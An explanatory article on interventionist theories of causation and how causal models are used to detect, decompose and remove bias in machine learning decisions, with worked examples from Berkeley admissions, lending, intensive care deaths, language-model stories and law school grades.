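# Interventional causality in detecting and mitigating machine learning bias

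## Defining a cause by what an intervention would change

Interventionism is a theory of causation on which X causes Y if some suitably isolated change to X, made from outside, would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the theory its best-known forms in the early 2000s. Researchers who study bias in machine learning have since adopted their definitions because the complaint that an algorithm turned people down *because of* their race or sex is a causal claim. Data on who got what are not enough to settle such a claim. The definitions also matter for explaining automated decisions to the people they affect, since many such explanations describe what would have had to be different to change the decision.

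A machine learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into an output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and postcode and return an estimated chance of default. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces this rule by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records of what past borrowers did. The lender usually then freezes the numbers, and the trained model is an ordinary function from inputs to output.

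People who call such a model biased may mean any of three things.

A *disparity* is an observed difference in outcomes between groups, whatever produced it. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) revisits this case because the departments, which made the decisions, each admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to the most selective departments.

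*Dataset bias* is a feature of the data that would make even an error-free learner rely on group membership, or on proxies for it such as a postcode. Suppose police officers stop people of one race more often out of prejudice. Their records may then seem to show more drug possession in that group. Loftus and colleagues point out that an understaffed force can use those records to justify continuing to stop people in that group.

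*Wrongful discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, without justification. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

Discrimination and disparity can each occur without the other. An employer who marks down every woman's application can still hire men and women at equal rates if the women who apply are better qualified. Berkeley's admissions figures seem to show a disparity without discrimination, although the statisticians who first analysed them blamed upbringing and schooling for steering women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A table can show a disparity, but to learn whether discrimination or a skewed way of collecting records lies behind it, one has to find out what produced the numbers.

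### Seeing a low barometer and setting one

The standard illustration of the problem is a barometer and a storm. In an invented set of 100 days, air pressure is low on 20, and a storm follows on 15 of those 20 and on no other day. A barometer reads low on 16 of the low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 4 of the other 80. It therefore reads low on 20 days, and storms follow on 12 of them (three-quarters of the 16 correct low readings). Someone who *sees* a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 60%.

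Now suppose someone opens the case every morning and pushes the needle to low. The chance of a storm is still 15%.

A barometer's reading helps predict storms because air pressure affects both. Pressure is a *confounder*, a variable that makes two others vary together without either causing the other. Moving the needle by hand breaks the link between pressure and the reading, so the reading no longer predicts storms. A model trained on ordinary weather records would rightly rely heavily on the barometer column. A postcode in a lender's records may likewise help predict repayment without affecting it.

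The needle has to be pushed in the right way, though, and most of the theory is about specifying what that way is. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price had proposed in 1993 that causes are whatever a free agent could use as a means to bring about their effects. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two cases in which a free act is misleading. An experimenter might check the air pressure first and freely choose to set the needle to match, so its position would still correlate with storms. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being treated raised their hopes. In both cases, the free act leaves a correlation between two things even though one doesn't cause the other.

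Woodward therefore drops freedom and puts conditions on the causal history of the change. An *intervention* I on X with respect to Y must satisfy four of them:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes lose their hold on it. The needle no longer responds to pressure.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The doctor's useless drug fails here.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I. The experimenter who checks the pressure fails here.
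4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

Woodward's 2003 book, as quoted in Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set is held fixed at some value.

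A variable can be a *direct* cause of an outcome without being a *total* cause. Suppose an exercise programme takes two kilograms off people by burning energy and puts two back on by making them eat more. Changing exercise alone then changes no one's weight, so exercise is not a total cause of weight. If we hold their food intake fixed, changing exercise does change their weight, so exercise is a direct cause. An auditor who reports that an attribute has "no effect" on a decision may have found this kind of cancellation.

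### Pearl's version: replacing one equation

Pearl starts from equations instead of conditions. A *structural causal model* has a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors with some probability distribution, and one equation for each observed variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and its background factors. The *causal graph* is a picture of the same thing, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Loftus and colleagues use a model with three variables, simplified here by setting every coefficient to 1:

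- Z = U_Z
- A = Z + U_A
- Y = A + Z + U_Y

The U terms are independent background factors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph has arrows from Z to A, from Z to Y and from A to Y, so Z is a confounder.

Each equation in the model describes how the variable on the left gets its value. An intervention that sets A to 1, written do(A = 1), replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into A. The assumption that one mechanism can be replaced without changing the others is called *modularity*, and critics dispute it for race and sex in particular.

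Under do(A = 1), Z still averages 0, so Y averages 1. If an analyst only observes A = 1, then on average half of that 1 came from Z, because Z and U_A contribute equally to A. Z therefore averages 0.5 and Y averages 1.5. The extra 0.5 in Y comes from confounding. Without A in the last equation, the model describes the barometer, where observing A = 1 still raises the expected Y by 0.5 but setting A = 1 does not change it.

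Data on the variables do not in general reveal which equations are right. The following example adds numbers to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. A model with the original equation for Z and a model with the new one fit every correlation among X, Y and Z equally well. But if an intervention raises Y by one unit, Z rises by 3 in the first model and does not change in the second.

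Woodward and Pearl agree about nearly every ordinary case but differ over whether an intervention must be possible. Pearl's operation simply sets a variable, regardless of what could set it. Woodward requires the intervention to be possible, in a generous sense. Nobody can change the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in other ways, but we can work out from Newton's theory what would happen if somebody did, and that is enough for him. He contrasts this with an "animal" variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven, where nobody knows what changing one into another would mean. Baumgartner shows that Woodward has been inconsistent about claims that something is a cause when nobody could intervene on it. Such a claim is false on his 2003 definition, but in a 2008 paper he treats it as lacking a clear sense. The difference between Woodward and Pearl matters here because some statisticians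 put race and sex in the same class as the animal variable.

### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. *Association* (seeing) concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x. *Intervention* (doing) concerns P(y | do(x)). *Counterfactual* questions (imagining) concern what Y would have been had X been x, in a particular case where X was x′ and Y was y′.

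A made-up school shows how far the answers can differ. Let

score = 60 + 10 × tutoring + u,

where tutoring is 1 or 0 and u stands for everything else about the student that affects the score. Half the students have u = 5 and half have u = −5. The weaker ones tend to look for help, so four in five of them take tutoring, against one in five of the stronger ones.

| Level | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
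| Association | What do tutored students score on average? | 67 |
| Intervention | What would the average be if the school tutored everyone? | 70 |
| Counterfactual | An untutored student scored 65. What would that student have scored with tutoring? | 75 |

Students would average 70 if all were tutored and 60 if none were, so tutoring raises scores by 10 points. But weaker students are more likely to be tutored, so the tutored group averages 67 and the untutored group averages 63. The school's records therefore show a difference of only 4 points.

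Calculating the 75 takes three steps, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls abduction, action and prediction. *Abduction* infers the background factors, u, from the evidence. An untutored student who scored 65 must have u = 5, since 60 + 0 + 5 = 65. *Action* replaces the equation for tutoring with tutoring = 1. *Prediction* runs the altered model with u = 5, which gives 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. If the evidence fits more than one value of u, abduction gives a probability for each value, and prediction gives a probability for each possible score.

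Pearl holds that information from one level can answer questions at that level or below it, but not above it. More data does not help. A shop cannot learn from sales records alone, however long, what happens if it doubles its prices. Sometimes an analyst can at best *bound* a quantity, which means giving a range for it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) covers such cases and notes that each higher level needs strictly stronger assumptions or data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning, which a lender would use to train its model, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying actions and recording what happens, at the level of intervention.

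There is a way up from association to intervention, but someone has to pay for it with assumptions. If the analyst has measured the confounder Z and knows that nothing else confounds X and Y, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

In words, we measure the association separately for each value of Z, then average the results, weighting each by how common that value is. For the barometer this gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.15, the correct answer, without anyone moving the needle. Showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data and the stated assumptions is called *identification*. However, with only these three variables, all joined by arrows, Pearl finds nothing in the data that could contradict the graph, so the answer is only as good as the assumed graph. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* applies this to fairness work,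 where questions about interventions and counterfactuals require subject-matter knowledge of how the data came about.

The step from interventions to counterfactuals is harder to justify, as the school example shows. Suppose a rival equation in which tutoring adds 10 points and also flips the sign of u, perhaps because it suits students who do badly in ordinary classes. In a randomised trial, the two equations give identical results. Half the untutored students score 65 and half 55, while half the tutored students score 75 and half 65. Under the rival equation, though, an untutored student who scored 65 would have scored 60 + 10 − 5 = 65 with tutoring, so tutoring would not have helped that student. A trial of any size cannot show which equation is right, because nobody can put the same student through the same year twice. Loftus and colleagues note that models can give the same predictions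 for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They still think counterfactuals suit questions of fairness, since a complaint of unfair treatment is usually about one person and not an average.

### Lewis's alternative

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals predates the interventionist one. For Lewis, "had X happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X happens, and he defined causation in terms of this kind of dependence between distinct events. A world counts as similar mostly if it avoids large violations of the laws of nature and matches actual events for as long as possible, so the most similar world is usually one where a small "miracle" brings X about. Kit Fine raised a well-known difficulty with the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." A world where someone had disconnected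 the switch and nothing happened looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Pearl avoids this problem by changing only what is needed to get the button pressed, which leaves the wiring intact. Lewis's approach is still in use, and in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a leading interventionist definition of "actual cause" (what caused this particular outcome) has an exact equivalent in Lewis-style conditionals that don't mention interventions. They attach a list of causal rules to each possible world and count shared rules towards similarity. This moves the causal information to a different part of the theory, and it seems unlikely to change the verdicts of anyone studying bias.

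### Whether the definition is circular

To intervene on X is to *cause* X to take some value, and all four of Woodward's conditions refer to causes, so the definition of "cause" is circular. Gijsbers and de Bruin, in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, do not think this makes the analysis wrong. They worry that if people need causal knowledge before they can make any causal judgement, it is mysterious how they acquire their first piece of it.

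Woodward admits that his definition is circular, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he remarks that his critics have understated the circularity. He replies that the definition does not presuppose the causal claim being tested. To find out whether a drug cures people, a researcher has to know that a coin toss decided who got it and that the toss could not have affected anyone's health in any other way, but does not have to know already whether the drug works. (Pearl's wording is more vulnerable to the objection, because his intervention on X leaves *every* other mechanism intact, including any mechanism from X to Y.) Woodward adds that his definition is not empty, because it disagrees with its rivals. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of the death, because an intervention that got the plant watered would have saved it. Theories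 that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect deny this.

This seems enough to answer the charge that the definition is trivial, but it does less to explain where causal knowledge begins. On that question, Gijsbers and de Bruin argue that people begin with the simpler idea of doing one thing and getting another, which they can apply without any theory, and then generalise to causes that are not actions. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's causal reasoning develops in about this order. Other philosophers would rather avoid the circularity by replacing interventions with Lewis's miracles. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* that one needs causal information to know where to put the miracles. Loftus and colleagues accept the circularity and treat intervention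 as a primitive, as geometry does with its basic terms. A causal conclusion about bias then always rests on some causal premise, which no dataset supplies by itself.

### Intervening on a model and intervening on the world

Some things are easier to intervene on than others, and a trained model is among the easiest. Anyone with access can take a rejected loan application, change the income field from 30,000 to 40,000, leave the other fields alone and run the program again. Woodward's conditions hold almost automatically, because the tester alone sets the income field and affects the output only through it. If the decision flips, the income field is a direct cause of the decision. Counterfactual questions about a particular applicant can be answered the same way. A program that always returns the same output for the same inputs has no unobserved background variables (u), so running it again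 with the changed input shows what it would have decided about that applicant.

Nobody can go back and change the applicant's income. If she had really earned 10,000 more, she might also have had smaller debts and lived at another address, so those fields would have changed too. Some real-world interventions are feasible, such as a school assigning tutoring by lottery. Most of the interventions that matter for bias are not, because no one can go back and give a generation of borrowers different schools or employers and see who then repays. Claims about the effects of such changes therefore rely on a structural causal model whose equations are assumed.

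The same causal sentence can describe either a program or the people it scores. "You would have got the loan if your income had been higher" (a *counterfactual explanation*) may mean that the program approved the loan when it was rerun with a higher income, or it may predict what would have happened if the person had actually earned more. The first claim can be true even when the second is false. Likewise, an auditor who changes the postcode field and sees the credit score drop has learned that the program uses postcodes. Rerunning the program won't show why people in that postcode default more often, if they do, because that depends on the borrowers and their history.

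## Splitting a disparity between groups into its causes

Many researchers who apply causal models to fairness start the search for bias with a gap between two groups. A protected attribute can affect an outcome along several causal paths, and part of its association with the outcome may not be causal. On this view, detecting bias means working out how much of the gap comes from each path and how much is non-causal. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) give the fullest statement of this position in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They argue that statistical measures alone cannot separate these mechanisms, even with unlimited data. They add that causal questions already arise in law, since plaintiffs in American discrimination cases often have to show a causal connection between a practice and a disparity.

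### What the Berkeley rates leave open

The Berkeley admissions figures are the field's usual example, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses them with causal models. Together, the six largest of the 101 departments admitted 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, a gap of 14 percentage points.

Yet four of those six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The largest, department A, admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to the two least selective departments, A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants. The other women applied to the remaining four departments, which each admitted between 6% and 37% of applicants of either sex.

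We can now ask a more precise question. Suppose every woman had kept her choice of department, but each department had admitted women at the rate at which it admitted men. The change in the women's overall rate would be

Σ_d [P(admitted | department d, man) − P(admitted | department d, woman)] × P(department d | woman).

Statisticians call this quantity the *natural direct effect*. Pearl describes it as the result of a hypothetical experiment in which women apply to the same departments but put "male" on the form. For the six largest departments it is close to zero, because women's admission rate would still have been about 30%. If the formula is the right one, nearly all of the 14-point gap came from the choice of department.

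Bhadane and colleagues point out that the direct effect can be zero because one department's preference for men cancels another's preference for women. Something similar happens in the Berkeley sum. If women had been admitted at the men's rates, department A would have admitted about 22 fewer women. Departments C and E, which admitted men slightly more often, would together have admitted about 30 more, though the differences in C and E are small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who wants to rule out discrimination therefore has to look at each department as well as the average.

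The statistician William Kruskal raised a more serious objection in an exchange with Peter Bickel, who had led the original analysis. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose women apply to a department only if they are well prepared, while half the men who apply are poorly prepared. The department admits 80% of well-prepared men, 20% of poorly prepared men and 50% of well-prepared women. Both sexes then have an admission rate of 50%, so the records look fair even though a well-prepared woman's chance of admission is 30 percentage points lower than a well-prepared man's.

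Bhadane and colleagues note that most later papers on Berkeley ignore this problem, and they work out what the data can still show if such a hidden cause may exist. Their test uses inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then add the two numbers. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, the sum cannot exceed 1. Among Berkeley's six largest departments it is never much above a third, so the figures are compatible both with no direct discrimination and with some. Going further requires assumptions about the unrecorded causes.

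### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the Berkeley diagram into a general template, the *standard fairness model*, which sorts variables into four groups:

- **X** is the protected attribute.
- **Z** holds background variables, such as age, that go along with X but that X does not cause.
- **W** holds the mediators, such as choice of department.
- **Y** is the outcome.

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow between X and Z means that they share unobserved causes. An analyst does not have to know how the variables inside Z or inside W affect one another. This saves work, because experts who cannot agree on a full causal graph of lending might well agree on which variables belong in which group. However, the analyst has to assume that, apart from the link between X and Z, no hidden variable affects two of the groups.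 Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis because this assumption may be false there.

The template allows three kinds of connection between X and Y. The *direct* effect follows the arrow from X to Y, the *indirect* effect passes through the mediators, and the *spurious* effect comes from the background variables. "Spurious" means only that X does not cause this part of the gap, which can still reflect a past injustice.

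Plečko and Bareinboim connect these effects to two legal doctrines. *Disparate treatment* forbids a decision-maker to use the protected attribute, which they interpret as requiring that there be no direct effect. *Disparate impact* concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, and in its most extreme form it would allow the attribute no effect on the outcome. Courts accept some harmful practices as a *business necessity*. For example, a university may have to consider which department someone applied to, even if sex influenced that choice. Applying such an exception requires knowing how much of the disparity came through the permitted path. A raw gap doesn't show this, which seems to be the strongest argument for the approach. Which paths deserve an exception is a moral and legal question that can't be settled mathematically.

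### The formula

The gap between two groups is easiest to split by turning one group into the other in three steps. Let m(a, b, c) be the average outcome for people whom the decision-maker treats as members of group a, whose mediators are what they would have been in group b, and whose background is that of group c. The average outcome in group 0 is then m(0, 0, 0), the average in group 1 is m(1, 1, 1), and the gap is

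m(1,1,1) − m(0,0,0) = [m(1,0,0) − m(0,0,0)] + [m(1,1,0) − m(1,0,0)] + [m(1,1,1) − m(1,1,0)].

The first bracket is the direct effect, the second the indirect effect and the third the spurious effect. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the last two for a change in the opposite direction and subtract them, which comes to the same thing.)

The equation itself is only arithmetic, since the terms in the middle cancel. The causal content is in those middle terms. Nobody has ever observed m(1,0,0), the average outcome for members of group 0 if a decision-maker treated them as group 1 while they kept the jobs, schools and health they have as members of group 0. It is a counterfactual quantity, on the third of Pearl's levels. If the standard fairness model is correct, however, the analyst can compute it from ordinary records:

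m(a, b, c) = Σ_{z,w} E[Y | X = a, Z = z, W = w] × P(W = w | X = b, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = c).

E[Y | …] is the average outcome among people with the stated characteristics. The graph justifies the equality. Every quantity on the right is an average or a frequency that we can estimate from a large enough dataset, as long as both groups contain people with each relevant combination of z and w.

### A lender with a 20-point gap

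Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants from group 0 and 60% from group 1. Let Z = 1 mean that an applicant is under 30, and W = 1 that the applicant has a stable job. In group 0, 60% are under 30 and 40% have a stable job. In group 1 the figures are the other way round, with 40% under 30 and 60% in a stable job. (To keep the sums short, age makes no difference to the chance of a stable job within a group.) The probability of approval is

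0.3 + 0.1X + 0.4W − 0.1Z.

This averages 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group 0 and 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.60 for group 1. The following three steps lead from one average to the other.

| Change made to group 0 | Approval rate afterwards | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | |
| The lender treats them as group 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 direct |
| They also have group 1's chance of a stable job | 0.58 | 0.08 indirect |
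| They also have group 1's ages | 0.60 | 0.02 spurious |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the *total causal effect*, 0.18. This is the difference in approval rates between do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), because an intervention on group membership would change the lender's treatment and people's jobs but not their ages. The observed gap of 0.20 slightly overstates this effect.

A second lender might approve everyone with a stable job and nobody else. Its approval rates would also be 40% and 60%, but its direct effect would be zero, and the whole 0.20 gap would come through jobs. Someone with both the approval rates and the employment records can tell the lenders apart, but the rates alone are not enough.

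Other ambiguities remain no matter how much data the lender collects. Suppose that Z = 1 meant living in a poor district, and that landlords had kept members of group 0 out of the better ones. Group membership would then be a cause of Z, so Z would be a mediator. Although the lender's records would be the same, the 0.02 would become part of the indirect effect, and the total causal effect would rise to 0.20.

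The loan example is also simpler than most real cases because a stable job raises everyone's probability of approval by the same amount. Suppose it instead added 0.4 in group 1 but only 0.2 in group 0. The approval rate in group 0 would fall to 0.32, and the gap would be 0.28. If we change the lender's treatment first and the jobs second, the direct effect is 0.18 and the indirect effect is 0.08. If we change the jobs first, the direct effect is 0.22 and the indirect effect is 0.04. Both orders are valid, so the size of each share is partly a matter of convention when the effect of one path depends on another. An auditor who reports "the direct effect" should say which order produced it.

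The size of each effect can depend heavily on how the variables are sorted. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built a tool that computes these effects and tried it on a well-known American census dataset in which women are more likely than men to have a low income. When they put education in Z and working hours in W, the gap was about 19 points, of which the direct effect made up about 16. When they put family relationship and native country in Z, and working hours and occupation in W, the gap was about 17 points, and 97% of it was spurious. They interpreted the second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

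That reading seems too generous. The relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it partly records sex, and adjusting for it removes much of what the analysis was supposed to measure. The records also contain hardly any women listed as husbands to compare with the men. Someone who thinks that being a wife affects a woman's pay, for instance through who looks after the children, would treat the column as a mediator. Both runs use the same arithmetic, and their results differ because of what the analyst believed about the columns.

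### Race and death in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest application so far, an analysis of hospital deaths among 1,035,890 intensive care patients, 38,736 of them Indigenous, at 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024. The paper repeats the analysis on 38,844 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, comparing 4,640 African-American patients with white patients. In both countries, about 7.5% of patients died in hospital.

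In Australia, the death rate was 0.4 points higher for Indigenous patients than for others, while in Boston it was 0.8 points higher for white patients than for African-American ones. Someone looking only at these raw gaps might conclude that the two health systems had opposite problems.

The team put age and sex in Z, along with the wealth of the patient's postcode in the Australian data. The mediators were chronic health, reason for admission and severity of illness. In the table, a positive number means the path raised deaths among majority patients relative to minority patients.

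| Percentage points | Australia | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in death rates (majority minus minority) | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each effect has the same sign in both countries. Minority patients were on average 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston, which lowered their risk of death. But they also arrived in worse chronic health and were more often admitted as emergencies, which raised it. The overall gap differs in sign only because these large effects nearly cancel, leaving a small difference that is positive in one country and negative in the other.

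The direct effect is puzzling because minority patients were *more* likely to survive than majority patients who matched them on every measured variable. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this, since the advantage appeared among patients admitted for medical reasons but not among surgical patients, and the two minority populations have very different ancestry. Unmeasured poverty also seems an unlikely explanation, because it should have made minority patients' survival worse.

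They suggest instead that poor access to family doctors lets treatable conditions get bad enough to need intensive care. Minority patients in the unit would then include more people who were less gravely ill than their records suggested. Some further evidence fits this explanation. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter it after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, a greater excess of Indigenous admissions tended to accompany a greater survival advantage, with a correlation of 0.45. In both countries, minority patients who survived were more likely to return to intensive care later.

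The study measured death rates, ages and admission counts, but it assumes that the variables are sorted correctly into Z and W and that there are no hidden common causes. The explanation about family doctors is a hypothesis, because the study did not directly measure access to primary care. The admission figures make it more plausible, but a correlation of 0.45 across 12 groups is fairly modest support, and the team says that differences in how common the diseases are could also matter.

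If the hypothesis is right, the "direct" effect comes from who enters the unit, a process that the diagram leaves out. In any such analysis, the direct effect includes whatever the measured mediators miss. Plečko and colleagues warn that the sign of an effect does not establish whether a group suffers discrimination, and here an apparent advantage probably reflects worse care earlier on. The decomposition was still useful because it revealed a harmful path and a protective one that needed explaining for African-American patients in Boston, where the raw figures showed no sign of a problem. The team then mapped excess Indigenous admissions by area, which directs attention to what happens before patients reach the hospital.

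### Language models that supply their own causes

A conventional machine learning model replaces a single mechanism. A lender's program decides on approval, but the applicants' ages and jobs come from the world. A language model, a program that generates text, can make up the whole applicant. Asked for a story about a 24-year-old woman, it may supply her education and income as well as her habits, and stereotypes can enter at each point. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the standard fairness model to cover this. He adds a switch to each mechanism, with one setting for the real world and one for the language model, and flips the switches one after another:

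1. A real survey supplies X, Z and W, and the model supplies only Y.
2. The survey supplies X and Z, and the model supplies W and Y.
3. The model supplies everything.

Computing the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each stage shows which of the model's mechanisms changed them.

Plečko used three American surveys from 2023, covering monthly marijuana use, diabetes and low pay, and sampled 8,192 people from each. He tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given the known facts about a person and wrote a short story that filled in the missing ones. A second language model then extracted those missing facts from the story. In a sample of 140 extractions, its answers matched a human reader's 96.4% of the time when the story was clear enough to judge.

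In the survey data, which serve as the baseline, a direct effect of 10.4 points accounted for almost the whole disparity in low pay between women and men. For diabetes, the direct effect added 5.7 points to the disparity against Black and Hispanic respondents and the indirect effect added 2.7, but their lower average age reduced it by 5.2.

The language models often got these effects wrong. Of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage in the surveys, each model exaggerated between 15% and 44% and reversed the sign of between 7% and 44%. Qwen 3.5 27B had the most reversals. When it generated everything, the direct effect on diabetes went from 5.7 points to −1.8, meaning that white people were at greater risk in its stories. Most of this change came at the first stage, when the model generated only the diagnosis. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their errors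 than models from different developers, though ten models are limited evidence for this.

Plečko's most striking example has weaker support. In the survey, minority respondents were 3.8 points less likely to use marijuana along the direct path. When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, they became 4.3 points more likely, with a margin of error of 2.9. Plečko concludes that the model holds a stereotyped belief. But the effect was −1.8 points when the model supplied only marijuana use, and −1.0 with a margin of 8.3 when it supplied everything. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. The reversal is clear at only one of the three stages, and it depends on the education and income that Gemma generates as well as on how it links race to marijuana use.

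This study involves both kinds of intervention. At the first stage, an experimenter can check an effect of race by changing one word in the prompt. The survey effects used as the baseline depend on the usual assumptions about the graph, which Plečko says people still have to supply. The second stage falls somewhere in between, because the model writes a character's income and marijuana use in the same story and nobody sets the income from outside. Treating income as a mediator assumes that the model's stories follow the causal order in the diagram, but a language model can just as easily determine the drug use first and then generate an income to match. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) study requests that reverse the causal order, such as asking a model to fill in a person's sex from their salary, in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*.

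## Removing unfair causal paths from a model's decisions

If bias is a protected attribute's effect along particular causal paths, the remedy is a decision rule in which the attribute has no effect along those paths. The simplest attempt is to hide the attribute from the model, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. The loan example shows why this is usually not enough.

That lender approved applicants with probability 0.3 + 0.1X + 0.4W − 0.1Z, where X is the applicant's group (0 or 1), W is 1 if the applicant has a stable job, and Z is 1 if the applicant is under 30. Deleting the 0.1X term removes the direct effect of 0.10. Group 0's approval rate stays at 40%, and group 1's falls from 60% to 50%. Of the remaining gap of 0.10, 0.08 is the effect of group through jobs and 0.02 comes from age.

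Retraining the model without the group column makes the remaining gap slightly larger. Suppose the groups are the same size and the lender fits a new formula to its old approvals, using only jobs and age. Applicants with stable jobs and applicants aged 30 or over are more likely to belong to group 1, so the new formula gives both features extra weight. The formula is about 0.35 + 0.42W − 0.12Z, and the gap rises from 10 points to 10.8.

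Hiding the attribute can even create unfairness where there was none. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer in a place where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let a driver's taste for red be A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggression, and let the expected cost of claims be 2U. An insurer that knows both taste and race can charge 2 × taste − 2A, which equals 2U, so the price depends only on aggression. An insurer that doesn't know race can only base the price on taste. If half the drivers are in the group and U has a variance of 1, the best-fitting charge is 1.6 per unit of taste, and members of the group pay 1.6 more than equally aggressive drivers outside it.

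### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter requirement. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Here X stands for all the other features, and U for the unobserved background factors. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and recompute everything that depends on it. In words, the prediction for this person should be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group, allowing for the different schooling, job and address they might then have had.

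Counterfactual fairness rules out both direct and indirect effects of the protected attribute A for each individual. A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction be the same under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Kusner and colleagues object that a model could satisfy the weaker rule while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

One way to meet the definition is to use only *non-descendants* of the attribute, meaning variables that it does not affect either directly or through other variables. Changing the attribute leaves these as they were, so it cannot change a prediction that depends only on them. In the loan example, age qualifies and having a stable job does not. Few recorded features qualify when the attribute is race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues also allow background factors inferred from the data. They describe three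 levels, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

1. Use only the recorded non-descendants.
2. Assume a hidden factor, such as a student's knowledge, that affects several recorded variables. Infer its probable value from those variables and the attribute.
3. Assume that each recorded variable is a function of its causes plus an error term. Calculate the error term and use it as an input.

They tried this on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced all of these scores, so they had no inputs to use at the first level. At the third level, they predicted each student's entrance test score and earlier grades from race and sex alone, then used the differences between the actual and predicted values as inputs. The table gives each model's root-mean-square error,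 which measures how far its predictions typically are from the actual first-year grades.

| Inputs to the model | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Everything except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |
| Error terms (level 3) | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the full model. This overstates the cost if the team is right about the data, because the models were trying to match grades that race and sex had already influenced. Some of the lost accuracy would then be accuracy in reproducing a bias. (A later section covers proofs that constraints of this kind can harm the people they should protect.)

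Kusner and colleagues also generated counterfactual versions of the students, with a different race or sex, and reran the first two models. The predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, which had only a weak effect on test scores in the fitted model. This check assumes the causal model is correct, so it can't show whether the inferred "knowledge" is real.

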